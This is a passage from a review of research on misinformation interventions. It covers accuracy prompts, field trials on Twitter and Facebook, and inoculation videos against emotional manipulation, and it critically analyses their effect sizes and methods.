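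| False headlines | 34.1 | 30.9 | −3.2 |
| True headlines | 39.6 | 40.4 | +0.8 |
| Sharing discernment | 5.5 | 9.5 | +4.0 |

If every answer had been a plain yes or no, a 10% relative reduction would mean that people shared about 31 of every 100 false headlines instead of 34, a fall of 3.4 percentage points. (The table shows 3.2 because it uses simple averages, while the 10% comes from a statistical model.) Pennycook and Rand also report that sharing discernment rose by 72%. This describes the same change, but the figure is much larger because the gap in sharing between true and false headlines was so small to begin with that a few points nearly doubled it.

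The lack of any drop for true headlines matters too, because making people reluctant to share everything would mostly suppress true news.

Pennycook and Rand combined only their own experiments, which let them include failures that never reached a journal, but their analysis cannot show whether other teams would get the same results. The effect on discernment was larger on Mechanical Turk than in samples that better resembled the US population, though it was significant in both. The prompts had no significant effect on participants who failed most of the attention checks. The researchers measured attention after the prompt, so this comparison isn't fully randomised, but people who ignore survey questions would probably ignore a prompt on a busy feed too.

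The largest test outside the United States is a 2023 study by Arechar and colleagues, with more than 34,000 people in 16 countries. A prompt reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4%, almost the same relative reduction as in the American experiments. Pennycook and Rand note that the effect was largest in countries where the gap between belief and sharing was widest, as the attention account predicts.

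Prompts also seem to work when headlines appear among other posts. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders to differentiate news* (2023) gave 1,524 Americans a simulated feed that mixed news with personal posts. Participants could scroll past, share or like each post. A prompt reduced sharing of false news by 8.8% relative to the control group and improved sharing discernment by 1.7 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). The prompt had no detectable effect on likes or on personal posts.

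### A smaller effect in a replication

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated an earlier experiment by Pennycook's group on COVID-19 headlines. They agreed beforehand to recruit 701 people and to add more only if the first round failed. The groups barely differed in the first round (p = .67). With 882 more participants, the prompt significantly improved sharing discernment (p = .017), but only by about half as much as in the original experiment.

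Even that p-value somewhat overstates the evidence. Collecting more data after a null result raises the risk of a false positive, and the researchers, following their preregistered plan, did not correct for this. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were only 1.7 times as likely with an effect of the prompt as without one, which is weak evidence.

On a six-point scale, willingness to share false headlines fell by 0.15 points, or 3% of the scale, about as much as in the 20 experiments. Willingness to share true headlines also fell, by 0.075 points, which was not statistically significant but halved the gain in discernment. In the original experiment, the prompt increased sharing of true headlines but, contrary to the preregistered prediction, did not reduce sharing of false ones. Prompts improved discernment in all three sets of results, but the changes in sharing that produced the improvement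 differed.

The choice of headlines could partly explain this. Roozenbeek and colleagues had to replace outdated headlines, and a prompt should increase sharing of true headlines only if people recognise them as true. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in a replication database, lists a second attempt to repeat the original study, in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States, and classes the results of both attempts as mixed.

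### Republicans and conservatives

In the Association for Psychological Science's *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, Roozenbeek suggests that partisanship may be one reason for the small effect of accuracy prompts. If Republicans care less than Democrats about accuracy, or believe more of the false headlines, prompts should help them less. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a study in which prompts had no effect on US conservatives or Spanish far-right voters.

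Pennycook and colleagues' data partly supported this concern. In their first two prompt experiments, discernment improved by 6.9 points out of 100 among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. Across the 20 experiments, prompts worked less well for Republicans than for Democrats on Mechanical Turk, but the difference was not significant in the more representative samples. Republicans on Mechanical Turk may be unusual, since they were no worse than Democrats at sharing accurately without a prompt, while Republicans in the other samples were worse.

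*On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) was then written as an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers on both sides of this dispute agreed on the tests before seeing the results. They combined 21 experiments, with 27,828 participants in total, and analysed the data in 70 ways, varying how they defined Republicans and conservatives, whom they excluded and which prompts they counted.

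Accuracy prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. The effect was significantly stronger among Democrats in half of the analyses. This difference was clearest for prompts that asked people to rate a single headline, which one team had considered a critical test. The difference did not appear consistently with other prompts or definitions.

Both teams were therefore partly right. The claim that prompts do nothing for Republicans looks wrong, at least for American survey participants, but the most widely tested prompt probably helps them less. The agreement among the 70 analyses shows that the result doesn't depend on one analytical choice, but they reuse the same data, so they don't count as 70 separate experiments.

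### Trials on Twitter and Facebook

All these experiments measured what people said they would share. To test actual sharing, Pennycook and colleagues found Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing websites that fact-checkers consider untrustworthy. They followed these users from accounts with names such as "CookingBot", and about 8% followed back, which made it possible to send them private messages. The 5,379 users in the experiment each received a message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate a non-political headline was.

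The researchers randomised the day on which each user got the message, so they could compare people who had just received it with people still waiting. They used fact-checkers' ratings to score the news sites that users linked to over the next 24 hours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Breitbart scored 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and *The New York Times* 0.93.

Before the message, the average score was 0.34. The message raised it by 0.007, or by about 0.016 after adjusting for days when users would not have shared any rated news. For comparison, the scores of Breitbart and Fox News differ by 0.23. The improvement came from retweets without comment, which people probably make with less thought than posts they write themselves.

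The researchers had registered several plans for analysing this trial but later realised that none would give a valid estimate, because the message could affect whether people tweeted at all. They instead ran 192 analyses, 82% of which showed a significant improvement. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one method, but it is less convincing than one from a single plan chosen in advance.

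*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger trials in which prompts appeared as advertisements. Researchers at Meta ran the first with 33,043,471 American Facebook users. Half saw an average of 3.2 prompts over three weeks in place of ordinary adverts. The main outcome was whether a user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first prompt. Posts counted as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's software had flagged them.

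| Facebook users | Relative fall | Absolute fall in the chance of sharing misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8% | 0.0038 percentage points (from about 0.211% to 0.207%) |
| Those who had shared misinformation in the previous week | 2.6% | 0.057 percentage points (from about 2.19% to 2.14%) |

The absolute figures are calculated from the coefficients, which Lin and colleagues report in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In their methods section, they describe a different multiplier, which would make every absolute figure ten times smaller. Even if the larger figures are correct, the prompts stopped only about 630 of the 16.5 million people in the treatment group from sharing misinformation in that hour. The prompts had no detectable effect on people who had not shared any in the previous week.

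The second trial consisted of three experiments with 75,763 Twitter users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites or potentially misleading political content. The treatment group was due to see about three prompts a day for at least eight days, and it shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw a prompt, and the estimated reduction for those users was 6.3%.

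The total of 75,763 excludes a fourth Twitter experiment, which involved about 81,000 users who had not recently shared low-quality links and found no effect. With all four experiments combined, the effect was small and not statistically significant. Lin and colleagues have a reasonable argument for analyzing that experiment separately, because a prompt cannot stop people from sharing things they were not going to share. But the 3.7% figure describes users who had recently shared low-quality links, and would be misleading as an estimate for Twitter as a whole.

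The experiments also measured misinformation imprecisely. Two of the three counted links to low-rated websites, which sometimes publish true stories. The third, in Canada, counted hashtags supporting a protest against vaccine rules, and a person can support a protest without saying anything false. The results were similar when the researchers counted links in all three experiments.

Field effects might add up in ways that these trials could not measure. If one person doesn't share a false story, their followers cannot pass it on. In computer simulations by Pennycook and colleagues, a 10% fall in each person's chance of sharing reduced the number of people who saw a story by up to 40%. The real effect would depend on how a platform chooses what to show people.

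### How long the effect lasts

The effect of accuracy prompts seems to last at least as long as a survey. In eight of the experiments that Pennycook and Rand combined, participants saw 20 to 30 headlines, and prompts improved discernment by 6.5 points out of 100 for the first four headlines and 4.5 points for the rest. This suggests that the effect drops early and then stays fairly stable, although the overall decline was not quite statistically significant (p = .062).

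On Facebook, the effect was detectable in the first hour but not over the full three weeks. This is unsurprising, because the average user saw about three prompts in those 504 hours. Even if each had worked perfectly for an hour, the prompts would have covered very little of the time people spent on the site.

The American Psychological Association's statement warns that nudges, such as accuracy prompts, seem to become less effective as people see more of them. The Twitter campaign showed no sign of this over its 8 to 22 days, but it used 50 different videos to keep people from tuning them out. The result may not apply to a platform that repeatedly shows the same message.

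### Sharing as a habit

In 2023, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood proposed a different explanation for careless sharing. They argue that likes and comments reward people for posting things that attract attention, until sharing becomes a habit. People then share posts automatically when they see them, with little thought about the consequences. In their research with 2,476 participants, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared. These people also shared news that went against their politics, which is hard to explain as party loyalty.

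In both accounts, people share without considering accuracy, but the accounts differ on how easily a reminder can change this. A prompt should work if people are briefly distracted, but people with a strong habit may answer the question about accuracy and then go back to sharing as before. Ceylan and colleagues therefore favour changing what platforms reward, so that people form habits of sharing accurate information.

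The field trials offer only indirect evidence. The private messages on Twitter improved quick retweets, which are presumably the most habitual kind of sharing, so habits do not make prompts useless. In the later Twitter trial, the effect was weaker among users who had previously shared more misinformation, as the habit account would predict, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .11). Past sharing is also a poor measure of habit, because people may share a lot of misinformation deliberately. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* says nobody knows how well prompts work on the few people who share enormous amounts of misinformation, since surveys may not include them.

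A better test would measure how habitually people share, then show a randomly chosen group of them an accuracy prompt. If habit is the obstacle, the prompt should have the least effect on the most habitual sharers, even when they can tell that a headline is false.

### Prompts and emotional headlines

The limited-attention model allows two opposite predictions about how well accuracy prompts work on emotional content. An infuriating headline may take up so much of a reader's attention that they don't consider whether it is true. A prompt should then help more than usual, because it reminds them to. But anger may also be a reason to share, as when someone wants to condemn a politician. If that reason outweighs accuracy, a prompt should help less, because the reader will share the headline even after considering whether it is true.

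Pennycook and Rand found some support for the first prediction. Prompts worked best with the sets of headlines that people shared least discerningly without a prompt. The researchers suggest that these headlines may be more distracting, perhaps because they are emotional or moral, but did not measure how emotional the headlines were. The pattern may be partly a statistical artefact. The effect of a prompt is the treatment group's discernment minus the control group's, so if the control group scores unusually low by chance, the prompt will look more effective.

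*Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* (Marie, Altay and Strickland, 2023) gives a reason to expect the second. In 12 experiments with 6,989 Americans, people preferred to share news that supported their side, especially on issues they considered morally important. In most of the experiments, the researchers described these as the issues most likely to trigger strong emotions. Warnings about political bias and about how sharing false news can damage a person's reputation slightly reduced sharing in some cases, but people still favoured their own side more on moral issues. These warnings were not standard accuracy prompts, though, and an issue can matter morally to someone who feels calm about a particular headline.

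One of the Facebook prompts was a nine-second video that pointed out that some stories use emotional language and encouraged people to check for accuracy. Among people who had recently shared misinformation, it reduced the chance of sharing misinformation again by 3.4%, the same as a random mixture of other prompts. A set of tips reduced it by 1.0%, but the three effects did not differ significantly. The trial did not separate emotional posts from calm ones, so the video may have worked simply as another reminder about accuracy.

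Small studies cannot settle the question. A 2025 study of adolescents tested prompts that targeted the valence of emotions, but its two samples had only 53 and 40 students. In the replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the prompt improved participants' discernment by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A simple comparison of two groups would need roughly 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

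A suitable experiment would write a calm and an emotional version of each headline, as Phillips and colleagues did in their work on belief, and randomly assign both the version and the prompt. It would need both true and false headlines, and a separate group to report how the headlines made them feel. The prompt should improve sharing discernment more for the emotional versions if emotion mainly distracts people, and less if it mainly gives them a reason to share.

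## Interventions aimed at emotion

Attempts to change how people feel have done little to protect them from false news. Telling people to hide their emotions did not help them spot false headlines, and making partisans slightly warmer towards their opponents did not detectably reduce how much false news they were willing to share. Psychological inoculation instead teaches readers to recognise emotional language meant to manipulate them. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has shown inoculation videos about this and other manipulation techniques to hundreds of millions of people.

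### A weakened dose of manipulation

Inoculation theory dates from the 1960s and compares persuasion to infection. Just as a vaccine prepares the body by exposing it to a weakened pathogen, a psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. Psychologists also call this prebunking, because the explanation comes before the falsehood.

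Early inoculations prepared people for particular arguments. Many recent ones teach people to recognize manipulation techniques, because very different falsehoods often use the same few tricks. This approach doesn't require anyone to predict the next false claim. One video for Instagram used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" to warn viewers about emotional manipulation.

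Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five videos, including one on emotional language. About 1,070 Americans took part in the first experiment on that video, and a similar number in a replication a year later. Participants watched either the 90-second video or one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random in a manipulative or neutral version. For each post, they said how far they agreed that it was manipulative, that it was trustworthy and that they would share it.

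The table shows how much the video widened the gap between ratings of neutral and manipulative posts, in Cohen's d.

| Outcome | First experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising manipulation | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Trusting neutral posts more | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Being more willing to share neutral posts | 0.21 | 0.34 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.49 means the average viewer of the video recognised manipulation better than 69% of the control group. For sharing, a d of 0.21 means the average viewer did better than 58% of the control group. In both experiments, the video improved recognition most and sharing least.

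Asking people whether a post is manipulative could make them less willing to share it, so the replication varied the order of the questions. The order made no significant difference. But every participant answered all the questions about every post, so after the first post, even those who answered the sharing question first knew that a question about manipulation would follow.

The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they showed some viewers a headline and asked which technique, if any, it used. The emotional-language video improved answers by only 0.05 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions that is interpreted much like d. If about half of people answer correctly, that is 2.5 percentage points. The effect for both videos together was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth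 having.

Even that small effect may not be entirely due to the videos. People could skip the advertisements, and the treatment group included only those who had watched for at least 30 seconds. The researchers matched the control group to them on demographics, but not on willingness to watch educational videos. Every test headline also contained a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had started to see emotional language everywhere would have scored as well as one who had learned to recognise it.

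### Emotional news can be true

One of the YouTube headlines described a sick pensioner who begged for help at a hospital and received "TERRIBLE medical care" after an "ENORMOUS wait". The wording is emotional, but the story could easily be true. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulative posts in their experiments did not always make verifiably false claims. The gaps in trust and sharing that they measured therefore differ from truth discernment and sharing discernment, which compare true items with false ones.

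In 2024, Pennycook and colleagues tested whether learning to spot emotional manipulation also helps people tell true headlines from false ones. Their five experiments, with 7,286 participants, used true and false headlines based on real news, in calm and emotionally manipulative versions that Phillips and colleagues also drew on. The inoculation video again helped people identify emotional manipulation, but neither the video nor an accuracy prompt improved truth discernment on its own. Combining the two did improve it, because people believed true headlines more.

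This is strong evidence that recognising manipulation and recognising falsehood are separate skills. Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky worked on both this research and the original study of the videos, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of rivals. The combined effect is also encouraging, because people tend to be too sceptical of true news. The prompt may have reminded viewers that a manipulative headline can still be accurate, but the improvement alone cannot show why it occurred.

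The design does put inoculation at a disadvantage. If true and false headlines are equally likely to be emotional, a reader who rejected every emotional headline would become no more discerning. But if 60% of the false headlines in a feed were emotionally manipulative and only 30% of the true ones were, the same reader would reject twice the share of false headlines as true ones, and so become more discerning.

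Emotional wording is a useful reason to check a story but a poor reason to reject it. Most news is true, so a reader who rejects headlines for their emotional wording could still reject far more true ones than false ones.

### The case for teaching the technique anyway

Van der Linden and colleagues defend inoculation partly by disputing what it should achieve. They argue that misleading content can influence people more than outright falsehoods, and that misinformation contains more negative emotion than reliable content. They accept that emotional content need not be fallacious, but object to emotional appeals that steer people away from evidence. Climate change is a serious threat, for example, but a campaigner can exaggerate it to frighten people. In their view, inoculation helps readers judge whether a claim is true while knowing that someone is trying to manipulate their feelings.

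This is a reasonable defence of teaching people about manipulation, but it does not address the finding that the lesson alone left truth discernment unchanged. Van der Linden and colleagues cite that research for a different finding, that pairing inoculation with an accuracy prompt can improve truth discernment.

They also report a much larger effect in a field study on Instagram than on YouTube. They showed a 19-second video to users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom, then asked some of them to identify the manipulation in an invented headline. Of 403 people who had seen the video, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of 403 people in a control group (h = 0.43). A second poll five months later found a similar gap of 22 percentage points.

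However, the people who answered in the two groups were probably not comparable. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers had to target 188,137 control users but only 45,285 treatment users, so the treatment group was more than four times as likely to respond (0.89% against 0.21%). People in the treatment group had also qualified for the poll by watching at least half of the video, so many may have been more interested in the subject. They clicked on a link about inoculation about three times as often as the control group. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the video on behaviour, but greater interest in the subject could also explain it.

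The poll had one question with two answers, and the control group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The wrong answer may have been unusually tempting to anyone who had not just heard the phrase "emotional manipulation". The five-month result is also surprising, because earlier research on the longer video found that its effect faded within 48 hours.

### Using the lesson in a feed

People scrolling through a feed have to remember the lesson without a question about manipulation to prompt them. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 3,832 participants in total. They interrupted a simulated feed with either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one, and recorded which posts people liked and shared.

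Two of the experiments used real tweets, and the video did not reduce engagement with the emotional ones. An emotional tweet may be neither manipulative nor false, so this is not necessarily a failure. The other two used the invented posts from the 2022 study. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts (d = 0.16) when the feed contained no other kind of manipulation. When the researchers added posts that used other techniques, such as personal attacks, the effect disappeared. The data from that experiment were about 50 times as likely if the video had no effect on sharing as if it had one.

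Wang and colleagues conclude that people struggle to apply what they have learned when nothing in the feed reminds them to. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that people could not recognise the technique, because the mixed feed included equally clear examples of it.

Inoculation has done better in other simulations. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people in the United Kingdom real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than "false" tags did. The study covered several forms of misinformation, so it provides less evidence about emotional manipulation in particular.

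### Two field studies on Twitter

In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues tested whether the emotional-language video changed what people posted on Twitter. They ran two preregistered advertising campaigns, in September 2021 and September 2022. They expected people who saw a 30-second version of the video to post and retweet less angry or fearful language and fewer links to unreliable news sites than people who saw a video about children's learning.

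The researchers found no meaningful change. In the first study, about 0.47% of the tweets with links in each group led to an unreliable site. But the result is weak evidence about the video's effect, because the researchers did not know who had seen it.

For privacy reasons, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the users on the researchers' lists and filled the rest of the audience with similar users it chose itself. The advertisements appeared only about 25% as many times as there were users on the lists. Multiplying 30% by 25%, the researchers estimated that at most 7.5% of listed users could have seen a video. The true figure may be nearer 4%, because Twitter counted far fewer video views than times the advertisements appeared on a screen. Some people in the control group may also have seen the inoculation video by mistake.

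Suppose the video made its viewers 10% less likely to share unreliable links. If only 7.5% of the treatment group saw it, the average reduction across the group would be 0.75%, which would lower the share of unreliable links from 0.470% to about 0.466%. The two groups in the first study differed by slightly more than that, in the opposite direction. Researchers would need roughly 180 times as many users to detect the diluted effect as they would if everyone in the treatment group had seen the video.

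The sample was also a problem, because many of the users may rarely have shared misinformation, leaving the video little to prevent. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe them as people who had previously shared misinformation, but recruited followers of people whose tweets other users had flagged as misleading.

The results also depended on how long a period the researchers analyzed. Comparing the two groups before and after the second campaign began, they found significant differences for most emotions over the whole period. With 24 or 12 hours on either side of the start, the differences involved other emotions and went in inconsistent directions, and with one hour they almost disappeared. Using a different statistical method, the researchers found no effect over the whole period, but a small increase in retweets of angry and sad content when they used hourly averages and stopped after 72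 hours.

Roozenbeek and colleagues treat these significant results as noise, which seems right. In one analysis they made 576 hourly comparisons, of which about six should fall below p = .01 by chance. They warn that a researcher who chose the most favorable period could report a success where there was none. The same warning applies to the accuracy prompts on Facebook, which had a detectable effect in the first hour but not over three weeks. A short effect can be real, but researchers need to choose which period to analyze before they see the data.

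Even a perfectly run campaign might have changed little. A video can reduce how much misinformation someone shares only if they are inclined to share some, are willing to reconsider, watch the video properly and see a post it applies to before the lesson fades. Roozenbeek and colleagues think few people meet all these conditions, partly because, in their view, most people who share misinformation do so out of partisanship or habit. Pennycook's group attributes much more sharing to inattention, in which case an intervention could help more people.

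### Better discernment or more doubt

Interventions that do not target emotion can also work. The megastudy *Combating misinformation*, led by the psychologist Lisa Fazio, tested nine interventions under identical conditions with 33,233 Americans. Participants judged true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics, or considered sharing them. Many interventions improved discernment in both belief and sharing, although they worked in different ways.

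Effect sizes from separate experiments are harder to compare. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) cite a d of 0.20 for brief tips on spotting false news, and the accuracy prompt in the 2021 replication improved sharing discernment by about 0.1. The pooled estimate for telling people to suppress their emotions converts to roughly −0.02. The emotional-language video's effects on sharing, 0.21 and 0.34, are numerically larger, but they come from comparing neutral with manipulative posts, while the other figures come from comparing true with false news. After a lesson on emotional wording, true and false news are harder to tell apart than neutral and manipulative posts.

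A gain in discernment may also be partly an illusion. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, and colleagues point out that the usual measure, the difference between average ratings of true and false items, can change when people merely become stricter about what they accept. If readers accept 90% of true items and 59% of false ones, the gap is 31 points. If they become stricter and accept 70% and 30%, the gap grows to 40 points. But their d′, which measures how well they tell true from false, is 1.05 in both cases.

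Several interventions seem to increase doubt. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that training made Americans more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

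Two recent meta-analyses used signal detection theory to separate discrimination from response bias, and their findings on inoculation conflict. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without making people more sceptical overall.

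*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares interventions from different experiments through their control groups. It covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people, 19,260 of them in the main analysis. The table shows its findings and how many people in the main analysis received each intervention.

| Intervention | People | Discrimination | Threshold for calling news true |
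|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy training | 5,015 | No improvement | Stricter |
| Writing letters to elders | 1,458 | No improvement | Stricter |
| Inoculation | 729 | No improvement | Stricter |
| Payment for accuracy | 1,246 | Better | No change |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Warnings about bias | 377 | No significant change | No significant change |
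| Feedback | 57 | No significant change | No significant change |

Simchon and colleagues had far more evidence on inoculation. Two of them, van der Linden and Lewandowsky, helped develop the videos, though this would be a stronger objection if they had relied only on their own judgement of which studies succeeded. A more serious problem is that many inoculation experiments define unreliable news as items that use a manipulation technique, so people who get better at telling reliable news from unreliable may partly be getting better at recognising the techniques. In 2023, other researchers reanalysed five studies of two inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call everything false, and no better at telling true from false when the true and false items were comparable.

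Results also differ between techniques. Biddlestone and colleagues tested videos about polarization, conspiracy theories and fake experts on 1,583 people. Each video helped viewers detect the manipulation it covered, but only the polarization video significantly improved their ability to distinguish manipulative from non-manipulative content. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) describe another meta-analysis, still under way in June 2025. They plan to compare discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) across many kinds of intervention, and said it was not yet clear which ones help people discriminate and which only make them more sceptical.
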